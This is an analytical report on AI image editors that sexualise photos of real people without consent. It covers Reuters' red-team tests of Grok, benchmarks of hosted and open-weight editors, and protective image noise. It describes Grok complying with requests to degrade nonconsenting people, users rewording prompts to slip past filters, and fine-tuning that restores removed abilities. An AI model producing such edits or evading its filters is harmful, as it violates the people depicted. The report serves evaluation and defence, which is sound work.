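Reuters ran the most informative test. Its *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported the result on 3 February, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the details. Nine reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, submitted photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed. They told Grok the subjects were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edit, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

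| Dates | Requests | Sexualised image produced | Share with no such image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 18% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 33% |

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

The last column is a generous measure of recall because it counts every failure to produce the picture as a correct detection, including the times Grok didn't respond, returned a generic error or drew somebody else. Only seven replies described the request as inappropriate. The improvement between the two rounds may be due to chance, which would produce a gap of that size about one time in ten even if nothing had changed. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had altered the model, the policy or neither.

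In these prompts, the user stated that the person depicted hadn't agreed, so a filter could have refused based on the text alone. It's hard to think of an easier case, so a recall of 18 or 33 per cent is a bad result for a system whose owner had just announced new protections.

Reuters put identical or nearly identical requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three declined to produce any images and typically warned about nonconsensual content. Hosted systems at the time were therefore well able to refuse such requests. Ren's later pilot supports this, since the five chatbots tested almost never went ahead after the depicted person had explicitly refused.

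The comparison doesn't show how the four systems rank on ordinary abuse, because someone who wants to undress a classmate in a photo has no reason to tell the system that she objects. Reuters also tested only requests that the systems should refuse, so its test doesn't show how often they refuse acceptable ones. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results cover only the milder sexualising edits that the European ban leaves out and on which companies' policies differ most.

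### Pictures that were still online in June

Reports continued after the winter, including one from NBC in April. In response, X's safety team said its rules forbid nonconsensual explicit deepfakes and the use of its tools to undress real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. In June, WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). IBTimes UK identifies the official as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. xAI and X did not answer WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared from the site.

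WIRED's finding is good evidence that the company failed to look for and remove such pictures, since it could have found them on its own website as the reporters did. The finding is weaker evidence about the editor's filter in June, because pictures online that month may have been made before the January changes. Dozens of examples also don't give a failure rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many pictures the site held.

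### xAI's explanation

xAI already had safeguards when the surge began. It told the Canadian regulator that it filtered requests and outputs, in part by checking for particular keywords, and compared pictures with lists of known child abuse material. Its terms prohibited pornographic depictions of a person's likeness. According to both companies, "adversarial users" then evaded these measures by rewording their requests in harmless-sounding language.

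Much of the surge needed no evasion, because Grok let people ask openly for sexualising edits that stopped short of nudity. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to make nude pictures but complied with requests for revealing clothes. Bouchaud found that the most frequent words in requests for images included "bikini" and "clothing", which hardly disguise the aim. Some users certainly did reword their requests to get past the safeguards, which is a familiar weakness of filters that read the prompt.

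A working filter on finished pictures should also have caught many of those made from reworded requests. Either xAI's output filter missed them or its rules allowed them.

xAI's risk assessment mentioned that people might use realistic pictures for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk given the existing safeguards. It did not anticipate that large numbers of users would generate them at the same time. xAI also saw no need to assess @Grok separately, reasoning that the account only gave people another route to existing functions. The Commissioner disagreed, because @Grok published each picture to everyone who could see the thread.

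X and xAI say that after 28 December they searched repeatedly for violating pictures, suspended accounts and reported some users to the police. xAI refined its classifiers, and X issued stricter internal guidelines on 16 and 22 January. In March, X told the regulator that these steps had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half.

### Half of what?

The Commissioner found that answer insufficient. X had not given the original total that it had halved, so nobody could work out how many sexualised deepfakes remained. People could still make and share them on X. xAI supplied no figures on how well its measures worked in the app and on the website. The companies had also taken more than ten days to introduce the main technical limits after starting their crisis procedure.

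Even if the counts are sound, a halving of violations is weak evidence of how good a filter is. If the number of abusive requests stays the same, violations fall by half when the filter's recall rises from 20 to 60 per cent, which still lets through two abusive requests in five, and also when it rises from 98 to 99 per cent, which lets through one in a hundred.

AI Forensics measured a much steeper fall than X reported, but the two figures may both be right because they measure different things. AI Forensics measured clothing in a sample of @Grok's pictures, while X counted violations of its own policy. If X began searching harder, it would find violations it used to miss, which would make the improvement look smaller. Without the underlying counts, it is impossible to tell whether this happened.

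The other numbers the companies gave the Commissioner were no more useful. X had removed 126 posts by 6 March after reports from users in Canada, but that figure depends on someone noticing a picture and reporting it. When asked how many harmful pictures the app and website had generated, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to estimate the number. Without such an estimate, neither xAI nor a regulator can know how well its filter works there.

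In response to the preliminary findings, xAI described further safeguards, including better detection of requests to remove or alter clothing, which had caused most of the trouble. It also described better recognition of minors and a ban on image generation by non-paying users in the app's main image tool. xAI was also testing a system that would take the context of a request into account. The Commissioner noticed that the companies said the safeguards "will improve" detection but did not show that they had.

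The Commissioner recommended suspending Grok's image tool on all products until the companies could show it was safe. The companies declined, but accepted an annual independent audit covering @Grok, the chatbot inside X and the app and website, with statistics on how well the safeguards work. They also promised quarterly reports with supporting evidence, and documents showing that they actively monitor for sexualised deepfakes. Those documents are due six months after the June report, which is about now.

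An audit could settle much of the dispute by running the same requests on each product and repeating them after every major update. It would need photographs of volunteers of both sexes, both blunt and reworded requests, and edits that stop short of nudity. It should also include legitimate edits, since xAI tightened Grok's filter under pressure and it may now refuse too many of them. None of the published tests of Grok measured how often it refuses legitimate edits.

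### Investigations still open

The European Commission announced an investigation into X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The outcome was still pending on 3 December, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). X had filed three annual risk reports under the Act, and none of them assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on the platform as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X was required to assess Grok because it was either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms will find it harder to exclude a built-in editor from their risk assessments.

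In Britain, Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, published an update on its own Grok investigation in October.

Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in late November. The states allege that the company deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users and misled the public about its safety (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). No court has tested these allegations yet, and they conflict with the companies' statement to the Canadian regulator that they never intended Grok to make such pictures.

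Independent researchers have had trouble getting the data needed to judge between these accounts. According to Marsh in *Sexualized images on X*, the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch says X blocked its research into AI-generated sexual images on the platform. The group considers such images a much wider problem than Grok. The lawsuits may bring out the data, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records.

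## Hosted and open-weight models compared

Unlike xAI with Grok, the developer of an open-weight model can't tighten its safeguards for people who have already downloaded it.

When a hosted service refuses an edit, the refusal often comes from one of the provider's checks on the account, the prompt, the source image or the finished picture, rather than from the image model. The model may add some protection if it has learned to answer a crude request with something milder, but in OpenAI's September tests the filter provided most of the protection against sexual content. A provider can also replace a weak filter, keep logs and suspend accounts.

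Someone who downloads an open-weight model receives its parameters and some code for running them. The only safeguards certain to come with the model are those trained into its parameters, such as an inability to draw naked bodies well. The developer may supply a separate filter, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. A design studio that offers the model to clients might keep the filter and add another, but the stranger who copied Mara's photograph has no reason to do either.

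The two categories overlap because a company can host a model whose weights are also public. Alibaba does this with its Qwen image editor, so researchers could test the same model both ways.

### One editor with and without a host

The test uses EditSafetyBench, the benchmark from *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*. Its 660 pictures cover eleven kinds of risk, including sexual content, violence, hate and politics. Half the pictures are safe and half unsafe, and AI models generated half of each group. Every picture goes with the same nine instructions, so each system received 5,940 requests. Three of the instructions are neutral (such as adjusting the brightness), three reduce risk (such as blurring private details), and three ask for something harmful. The benchmark counts a request as blocked if the system refused it or kept returning an error.

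| System | Harmful instructions blocked | Neutral edits to unsafe pictures blocked | Harmless edits wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Qwen, hosted by Alibaba | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, run locally | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two Qwen systems share a base model, so the difference between them roughly measures how much protection Alibaba's hosting adds. It adds very little against harmful instructions. Gemini and GPT blocked more than ten times as many of these instructions, so a provider's choice of safeguards seems to matter far more than hosting itself.

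Mara's holiday photograph would count as a safe picture. The hosted version of Qwen did even worse on harmful instructions applied to safe pictures, blocking 2.1 per cent, against 86.9 per cent for Gemini and 81.5 per cent for GPT. The researchers also tested Gemini and GPT on 200 everyday photographs from another dataset. Gemini blocked 88.8 per cent of the harmful instructions, but GPT blocked only 68.5 per cent. GPT was apparently more cautious when the picture itself touched on a risky subject, which would leave ordinary photographs with less protection.

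The table's middle column is harder to judge. Brightening a violent news photograph does no obvious new harm, and *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* accepts that the right response is debatable. The harmful instructions are better evidence that the systems relied mainly on text, because it made almost no difference whether the picture was safe. Gemini allowed 13.1 per cent of them on safe pictures and 12.7 per cent on unsafe ones. GPT also blocked one harmful instruction every time but allowed another a third of the time, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave both texts the same score. GPT seems to have reacted to particular words more than it judged what the edit would do.

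The wrongful refusals in the last column include refusals of requests to make a picture less harmful. They also come from a set in which even the safe pictures have risky themes. On the 200 everyday photographs, the wrongful refusal rate dropped to 3.6 per cent for Gemini and 0.7 per cent for GPT.

Sexual content was the main exception to the reliance on text. The next table shows the share of sexual requests blocked across all nine instructions.

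| System | Safe pictures | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 34.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT | 39.6% | 85.2% |
| Qwen, hosted | 4.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen, run locally | 0% | 0% |

A third of the instructions are harmful, so a good filter would block about a third of the requests in the first column. The second column shows that the hosted systems respond to the source image when it is sexually explicit. Alibaba's filter seems to check for little else. One in eleven unsafe pictures is sexual, but these account for nearly half of the filter's blocks on unsafe pictures. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* attributes this to the long development of nudity classifiers.

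This strength would help Mara only if the service also ran the classifier on the finished picture.

The results were published in November 2026 but cover older models: gemini-2.5-flash-image, gpt-image-1-mini, and versions of Qwen's editor from late 2025. Google and OpenAI have since released newer image models. GPT's 81.6 per cent is not comparable with the 96.1 per cent OpenAI reported for the filter in ChatGPT Images 2.0, a different product tested on different prompts. The harmful instructions had to fit any picture, from a ballot box to a portrait, so none of the results measures recall for sexualising edits alone.

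### When nothing is refused

A model that never refuses doesn't always produce the harmful image, since it may misunderstand the request or edit badly. EditSafetyBench records only whether a system returned an image. UniSAFE also uses three AI models to rate the image, and their combined ratings agreed closely with those of human annotators.

In the editing task, the source image and the instruction each look harmless, and the harm appears only when the model combines them. GPT-5 produced a harmful picture in 29.0 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 51.6 per cent. The eight open-weight editors ranged from 36.2 per cent for UniLiP to 57.4 per cent for Qwen-Image and averaged about 47 per cent. None of the open-weight models refused anything, yet five of the eight produced harmful pictures less often than Gemini.

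When the task was to merge two pictures, the open-weight models that could do it gave harmful results in 27.6 per cent of cases on average, against 39.2 per cent for the two commercial systems. *UniSAFE* suggests that the open-weight models often failed to understand the instruction and drew something arbitrary instead. It would be a mistake to call those five models safer, because this kind of protection disappears as the models improve.

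Whether it is already disappearing is less clear. *UniSAFE* reports a correlation of 0.53 between a model's image-quality score and its rate of harmful pictures. But the correlation calculated from the scores of the four models it lists as support is about −0.28, and four models are too few to settle the question either way.

The refusals are consistent with a system made of separate parts. When GPT-5 refused tasks that produce text, it mostly did so in its own words. In tasks that produce images, every refusal by GPT-5 or Gemini was a block by the surrounding system, which returned an error or nothing. Most of GPT-5's safe results came from these blocks rather than from harmless images. The weights of such a model alone would probably lack most of its protection.

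*UniSAFE* describes models as relatively robust on sexual content, based on results for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and the open-weight OmniGen2. The models did worse on violence and on illegal or dangerous activities. However, the sexual category covers explicit nudity, sexual acts and sexual violence, so an edit that puts a colleague in a bikini falls outside it. Privacy is a category only for text, and the closest category for images concerns the use of someone's name or face to sell things. The source images are also all generated, so the benchmark can't show how often an editor would sexualise a photograph of a real person.

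### Famous faces from a written prompt

Sony AI came closer to testing whether models recognize real people. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues ran eleven private and three open-weight models on prompts for celebrities, fictional characters and company logos (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). For each of 46 celebrities, three prompts gave the name and six only described the person's appearance. The models had to draw the celebrity from text, without a source image.

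The three open-weight models refused no prompts, as in the other two benchmarks. Among the hosted models, two from Amazon and one from Runway refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity or character. Stability AI's three hosted models refused only about 1 per cent of all prompts, another sign that hosting alone doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse.

For celebrities whom the prompt described but didn't name, the per-model results give these averages.

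| Form of description | Refused, private models | Refused, open-weight models | Recognisable, private models | Recognisable, open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 words | 7% | 0% | 9% | 6% |
| About 60 words | 8% | 0% | 8% | 6% |
| List of keywords | 5% | 0% | 8% | 3% |

The open-weight models produced slightly fewer recognisable celebrities than the hosted models even though they had no filter, partly because many of the descriptions were vague. A prompt for a tall actor with blue eyes and a strong jaw fits many men, so a model can draw someone other than the celebrity without refusing the prompt. The averages for the hosted models also combine very different results. Google's Nano Banana refused 39 per cent of the short descriptions but only 4 per cent of the keyword lists, while Imagen 4, also from Google, refused at most 1 per cent of any kind of prompt and produced a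 recognisable celebrity for up to 20 per cent.

Across celebrities, characters and logos together, including a name raised the share of prompts that led to a recognisable result from a little over a quarter to about half. Celebrities had by far the lowest rate of recognisable results of the five categories, although models refused requests for them less often than for any category except logos. In one set of examples, 56 requests for the actor Daniel Craig, some by name and some by description, led to 7 refusals and 19 recognisable pictures. The model that Hoag and colleagues used to recognise faces classified the other 30 as somebody else. That model was right only 68 per cent of the time on a separate test set, so small differences between systems mean little.

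This kind of test has almost no bearing on Mara, who isn't famous. *NAMESAKES* (2026), a study that compares generated faces with photographs of more than a thousand public figures from Wikipedia, finds that models often reproduce celebrities accurately. When a model hasn't learned the face that goes with a name, it generates a plausible one from the demographic hints in the name. Typing Mara's name would therefore produce a made-up face. An image editor doesn't need her name, because the stranger supplies her likeness with the photograph.

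### No benchmark varies consent

To test whether a model can tell when an edit targets a real, nonconsenting person, a benchmark would have to vary whether the person is real and whether they consented, while keeping the rest of the request the same. No published image-editing benchmark appears to do this for either fact.

EditSafetyBench comes closest to testing whether models can tell if a person is real, because it balances human-made and generated pictures. Gemini, GPT and the local Qwen each allowed edits to the two kinds at rates within two percentage points of each other, which suggests that a picture's origin has little effect on their filters. But the pictures cover subjects from spam to self-harm, and many may not show a person. A generated picture can also show a real person's likeness, so even for pictures with faces, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the person being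 real.

The nearest test of consent is Ren's pilot, which gave chatbots records of permission as text and asked them to decide about non-sexual uses. Ren also reviewed related work up to 29 November 2026 and found several benchmarks that vary whether an AI agent has permission to act, for example when carrying out a user's task, but none of them concerns permission to use someone's likeness in an image. Ren notes that Sony AI's benchmark measures whether models block a likeness but doesn't vary whether the use is authorised.

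Ethical concerns explain part of the gap. *VETO* (2026), which includes a benchmark of harmful edits, used only generated source images, partly to avoid the privacy problems of using real people. For edits meant to defame someone, it needed realistic but fictitious faces. That decision is sound, but it means the benchmark can't test whether an editor treats real people differently.

Another reason is that the editors in these tests accept a picture and an instruction but have no separate place for a verified consent record. A researcher could state in the prompt that the person has agreed, but that would test only how the system responds to an unverified claim. Testing consent properly requires a service that checks it, and a local model without any filter would make the same edit whether or not the person had consented.

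### Taking sexual content out of the model

If a filter around an open-weight model is optional, the developer can try to make the model itself worse at producing sexual images, for example by removing such images from the training data. Large public collections often include a score for how likely each picture is to be sexual or otherwise unsuitable, and a developer can drop everything above a chosen value. In *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), researchers who retrained a model kept only pictures that scored below 0.2, which left more than 90 per cent of their collection. They note that developers seldom publish details of their training data, so outsiders usually can't check how thoroughly it was filtered.

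Companies can also reverse a decision to exclude sexual content from training. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that Stability AI appears to have resumed training on such content after a backlash, with its SDXL model of July 2023. The company's technical report on SDXL gave no details about this.

The other approach is to alter a finished model so that it stops producing nudity. This works well on an old model by the usual measure. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022, on 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate pictures. A detector found 646 exposed body parts in the original model's output and 15 after further training. Other recent methods left between 18 and 23. The strictest training may make the model worse at drawing related subjects, which matters to anyone who needs medical or artistic pictures.

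It is less certain how far such results apply to the models people use now. According to *OPSD-Erase* (2026), many earlier methods depend so closely on the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that researchers can't apply them directly to Z-Image, a newer open-weight model.

A larger difficulty is that anyone who has the weights can train the model further, or fine-tune it, with far less data and computing power than training from scratch takes. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examined whether leaving a subject out of the training data keeps a model from drawing it. In a harmless demonstration, fine-tuning on a small collection of pictures let a filtered model draw a particular cartoon character, and draw it wearing glasses. The study concludes that filtering provides limited protection for models with private weights and none for models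 with public weights.

"None" may be a little too strong. *Video Deepfake Abuse* cites a method that made models withstand up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual content while still learning from ordinary pictures. That could stop a casual attempt, but it doesn't show whether a longer one would succeed. The paper therefore argues that developers should test open-weight models by fine-tuning them for harm before release, and finds little precedent for doing so. The three benchmarks above tested their open-weight models as published, so the results show how those models behave when users don't modify them.

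Even a model that could never relearn nudity would only partly solve the problem. It could still put Mara in a bikini unless the developer also removed swimwear, which would make the model useless to a swimwear shop. Removing a headscarf only requires the ability to draw hair, which no developer would take out of an image model. The model would also treat Mara and the stranger alike, because parameters fixed before release can't reflect her decision about a particular edit.

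### What people use to make these pictures

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied actual abuse on a section of the 4chan forum where users ask one another for sexual images of real people. In posts from 41 days starting in late January 2026, they identified 24,105 items of AI-generated or AI-altered sexual content, about a third of them videos. They used detectors to pick out the images but counted all the videos, because a manual check of 200 had found that over 98 per cent were AI-generated sexual content. They then used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item.

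| Type of item | Number | Most common sources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly generated scenes | 13,539 | Stable Diffusion family 42.4%, Flux 15.3% |
| Videos | 8,203 | Wan 66.5%, Hunyuan 7.3% |
| Photographs with the clothing removed | 2,363 | Not attributed |

All the leading models have public weights. The developers of Wan, one of these models, say they filtered all inappropriate content out of its training data, but Cui and colleagues point out that users can fine-tune the base model to produce such content anyway. Wan's share of the videos is a good reason to doubt that careful data filtering protects people once the weights are public.

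The last row is the closest match to an edit of Mara's photograph, but its sources are unknown. Detectors tend to classify a picture as real when most of it is still an authentic photograph, so Cui and colleagues didn't try to identify the model. The videos give better evidence about source images because they typically start from a single ordinary photograph of the person.

Non-celebrities made up 55.8 per cent of the targets, even though the study counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. The classifier behind this figure was right 88 per cent of the time on a small test set. If it misclassified celebrities and non-celebrities at the same rate, correcting for its errors would raise the share slightly. The large share of non-celebrities is another reason to expect little from a filter that recognises only famous faces.

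The forum isn't representative of all abuse. The people who fulfil requests there have the hardware and skill to run models themselves, while those making the requests generally don't. Someone without those skills is more likely to use a website. Grok's public account alone posted far more sexualised pictures in eleven days than Cui and colleagues found in 41 days, though many of Grok's were milder. Restricting open-weight models or improving the filters on hosted ones would therefore leave a large part of the problem in place if either were done alone.

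The forum's users also shared links to hosted tools, including general-purpose services such as Grok and Meta AI. In a few cases, people had bypassed the restrictions on such services. According to an October 2026 report, current OpenAI and Google models could also still produce explicit images.

Other links led to websites built for undressing people in photographs. An earlier audit of 20 such sites, cited by Cui and colleagues, found that users need only upload a photograph and click, and that some sites charge as little as six US cents a picture. These sites are also hosted services, so their operators could inspect every request as OpenAI does, but refusing would end their business. The forum study doesn't establish which models the sites run on. An open-weight model would suit them because no outside provider could cut off their access, but this is only an inference from their incentives.

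The websites where users share fine-tuned models, chiefly Hugging Face and Civitai, are intermediaries between the developers and the people who make these pictures. A fine-tuned model can be a small add-on file that lets a larger model draw a particular person. On the forum, Cui and colleagues found working links to 4,216 fine-tuned models, of which 1,451 were openly described as sexual. Of those, 864 reproduced a specific person, and 98.6 per cent of the 864 were of famous women.

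A sharing site can forbid and delete such files, but that works only if no one has kept a copy. Nearly all the sexual models on the forum came through a single archive of files that other sites had removed. Of the models there, 99.6 per cent had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. At least 63 per cent had been deleted from the original site at some point, but people could still download them. Cui and colleagues conclude that sharing sites should focus on checking models before publishing them. That check is fairly practical for a file that reproduces one named person, because the uploader usually says who the person is. It is much harder for a general model that can undress anyone, because the file contains no one's name or face and the user supplies the victim's photograph later.

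## Protecting the photograph when the model will not refuse

When the stranger runs an open-weight editor at home, nobody else can enforce a check on it. But Mara can change the photograph before she posts it by adding a protective perturbation, which is faint noise meant to make later edits fail. The holiday photograph still looks the same to people, but an editor that tries to alter it should produce something garbled or unrelated.

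Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) proposed PhotoGuard, this defence against diffusion editors, in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*. They want to take away the ease that AI has added to malicious editing. They don't expect to stop it altogether, since people could already fake pictures in Photoshop.

### How the noise works

Write *x* for the original photograph and *δ* for the noise, so that Mara publishes *x* + *δ*. To keep the noise faint, no colour value in any pixel may change by more than a small bound *ε*:

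|*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every value *i*.

Colour values usually run from 0 to 255. Salman and colleagues used a bound of 16, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere between 104 and 136.

Within that bound, the noise has to mislead the editor. Many editors begin by compressing the source image into a grid of numbers, *E*(*x*). The simpler version of PhotoGuard looks for noise that makes this grid resemble *z*, the grid for a plain grey picture:

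minimise ‖*E*(*x* + *δ*) − *z*‖², with every |*δ*ᵢ| ≤ *ε*.

A program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the distance, adjusts every pixel slightly to reduce it, trims any change that exceeds the bound, and repeats. A person looking at the result still sees Mara, while the editor starts from something closer to a grey rectangle. Random noise of the same strength left the edits almost unchanged, so the protection comes from the computed pattern.

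Unlike refusal, this doesn't require judging the request. The editor runs as usual and produces a bad picture, whether or not its operator cares about consent. If Mara's partner and the stranger both use the posted copy, the noise spoils both their edits, but Mara keeps the clean original and can give it to her partner. Their requests would then use different files, unlike in the earlier example. However, she can't take the original back if she changes her mind.

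### Noise that triggers a refusal

Protecting photographs from hosted editors requires a different approach. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested PhotoGuard and several later methods on GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine, and found that none gave effective protection. The paper's own method adds noise that makes the service's safety monitor misclassify the photograph as forbidden content, rather than disrupting the image model. In June 2026, each of the three services refused to edit more than 88 per cent of the photographs treated this way.

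The method deliberately causes a refusal that the service would consider wrongful. It therefore depends on the operator's moderation and does nothing against an editor run without a monitor. Providers can also change their monitors without notice, which could weaken the effect. A social network with a similar filter might also misclassify Mara's holiday photograph as pornography and remove it.

### Testing the noise against nudification

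Researchers have built several successors to PhotoGuard for inpainting, which regenerates only a chosen region. *DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) disrupts the first step of generation, when inpainting models already draw details such as a face. It also computes the noise for many variations of the edited region. *AdvPaint* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) disrupts attention, the mechanism an editing model uses to relate parts of the picture to one another and to the instruction. *DiffVax* trains a network to add the noise in a single pass.

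Their tests mostly used the wrong kind of edit for judging protection against undressing. The benchmark by Choi and colleagues has 42 images, 32 of them celebrity portraits. Its edits keep the person and replace the background, for example to make a celebrity appear to be under arrest. Someone who undresses Mara in a photograph instead replaces her body and keeps her face and the beach.

Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026), in *BodyBench*, tested all four methods against that edit. To avoid sexualising anyone real, they generated 648 clothed adults, balanced between women and men and across 27 nationalities. They scored each edited picture in three ways:

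- **Sexualisation (S)** runs from 0 to 2. A detector adds 1 if it finds an exposed body part, and a second program adds the share of the body that is bare skin.
- **Naturalness (N)** comes from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. It estimates how convincing the result is.
- **Recognisability (R)** compares face embeddings of the original and edited faces, on a scale from −1 to 1.

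The headline figure uses only the first of these:

DefenseScore = 1 − *S*/2.

AdvPaint's average *S* was 0.098 when the region it was set to protect matched the edited region exactly, which gives a score of 1 − 0.098/2 = 0.951. Because the score comes from an average, it doesn't show what share of edits failed. A score of 0.5 could mean that half the pictures had an *S* of 2 and the rest had 0, or that every picture had an *S* of 1.

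The match between the two regions mattered a great deal. As they diverged, AdvPaint's score fell from 0.951 to 0.739, then 0.457 and finally 0.283. The table gives rounded scores for the version of each method that assumes an edit to the body.

| Protection | Exact match | Small mismatch | Medium mismatch | Large mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
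| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The top row is the baseline for each score, because the editor often failed to produce nudity even from an unprotected picture. When the regions matched exactly, PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than no protection, while DiffVax did better, but only with plainly visible noise. DiffusionGuard's allowance for different regions seems to have helped, since its score fell more slowly than the others, though it started low. AdvPaint kept some advantage even at the largest mismatch, but the average picture was still heavily sexualised. Mara can't count on the exact match in the first column, because she can't know which region a stranger will choose.

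The recognisability scores look more encouraging. With an exact match, AdvPaint cut the average resemblance to the original face from 0.60 to 0.09, and PhotoGuard cut it to 0.10. Qiwei and colleagues see little benefit in this when the body remains sexualised. The attacker still has the original photograph, and reducing the resemblance doesn't reduce the violation proportionally.

All these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an editing model released in 2022. This favours the defences, because their developers built and tested them on that model. Qiwei and colleagues expect the defences to do worse on the newer models that nudification services use. The automatic scoring may also overstate how well the defences work, because it sometimes counted the noise as clothing and missed bare skin. And because the benchmark concerns nudity, it provides little evidence about edits that put someone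 in a bikini.

### Why pixel differences suggested better protection

Earlier studies often edited a protected and an unprotected copy of the same picture and measured how far the two results differed. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ mean squared difference between pixel values).

Researchers took a low PSNR as a sign of protection because it means that the noise changed the result. But two nude pictures of the same woman can differ in pose, colour and background, and so have a low PSNR, while both do the same harm. The edit of the unprotected copy is also a poor reference because it sometimes fails even without the noise.

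Qiwei and colleagues found that PSNR correlated only weakly with DefenseScore, at −0.16, as did SSIM, which compares the structure of two pictures, at −0.18. A good measure of protection would fall steadily as DefenseScore rose, giving a correlation close to −1. PSNR and SSIM each account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in DefenseScore. A measure of how well the picture matched the written instruction did better, at −0.55, but it responds to the whole scene and not specifically to nudity.

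### Protection against current open-weight editors

*VETO* describes a method for newer open-weight editors that people run on their own computers. These editors follow a written instruction without a marked region and can move a person from a photograph into a new scene. While generating the image, they repeatedly use details from the source image through attention.

The method adds noise that makes this lookup unselective. If *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention that part *i* of one image gives to part *j* of the other, the program maximises the entropy

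*H* = −Σ *a*ᵢⱼ log *a*ᵢⱼ,

both from the new picture to the source and in the other direction. Suppose the editor is drawing Mara's left eye and can look at four parts of her photograph. If 97 per cent of its attention goes to the eye and 1 per cent to each of the other parts, the entropy is about 0.17. If each part gets a quarter, it is about 1.39, and the editor has no good way to pick out the eye. The program doesn't need to know what the stranger will ask for.

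The researchers tested the method with 300 editing tasks on two current editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. An edit counted as successful only if it followed the instruction, kept the person or scene recognisable and looked convincing. An AI model and human raters judged the results separately.

| Editor | Judge | Successful edits, unprotected | Successful edits, protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 | AI model | 81.0% | 3.3% |
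| FLUX.2 | People | 89.0% | 4.0% |
| FIBO-Edit | AI model | 58.0% | 10.0% |
| FIBO-Edit | People | 72.3% | 14.7% |

Protection against FLUX.2 required very little noise, with a bound of 4 out of 255, while FIBO-Edit needed 12. The protection computed for FLUX.2 also worked on four variants of that model, including a faster one and a smaller one, where between 1.3 and 6.0 per cent of edits succeeded. A single pattern could protect a picture against both editors, but only because the researchers had computed it for both. On 40 ordinary photographs, protection reduced FLUX.2's success rate from 75 to 2.5 per cent, or one successful edit in 40. With so few photographs, the true rate could be above 10 per cent.

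These results are much better than those in *BodyBench*, but the 300 tasks covered general edits, defamation and graphic violence, not sexualising edits. The earlier methods show that success on other edits can be a poor predictor of protection against nudification. This method may well help there too, since it interferes with the editor's use of the source image whatever the instruction, but someone would have to test it on sexualising edits before Mara could rely on it.

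The study also included no hosted editors. Ordinary image processing can substantially weaken the protection, even when nobody intends it to. The researchers could make the noise more durable, but only with more visible distortion. Repeated attempts also help an attacker. When the researchers tried each edit five times on FLUX.2, at least one attempt succeeded in 7.3 per cent of cases.

### The burden on the people at risk

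Refusal protects Mara even if she has never heard of the service. To use protective noise, she has to know about the threat, find the software and run it on every picture before posting it. Computing the VETO noise for FLUX.2 took about 70 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor and used far more memory than a phone has.

Faster methods exist. *DiffVax* reports reducing the time from days to milliseconds, and *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) offers one reusable pattern that needs no graphics processor. But DiffVax gave almost no benefit against nudification once the regions differed even slightly, and *BodyBench* didn't test the reusable pattern.

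Even noise that was effective and easy to apply would protect only the pictures that Mara treats. Like a hash list of her photographs, it would miss those that other people take or post. It also can't protect copies of her older pictures that people have already saved.

Even if protection rarely fails on any one photograph, a person who posts many protected photographs can still face a high risk that at least one will be successfully edited. Suppose Mara has 20 of them online and an edit of each has a 3.3 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one edit succeeds is 1 − 0.967²⁰, or about 49 per cent. The real success rate for sexualising edits is unknown, and the outcomes for different photographs may not be independent.

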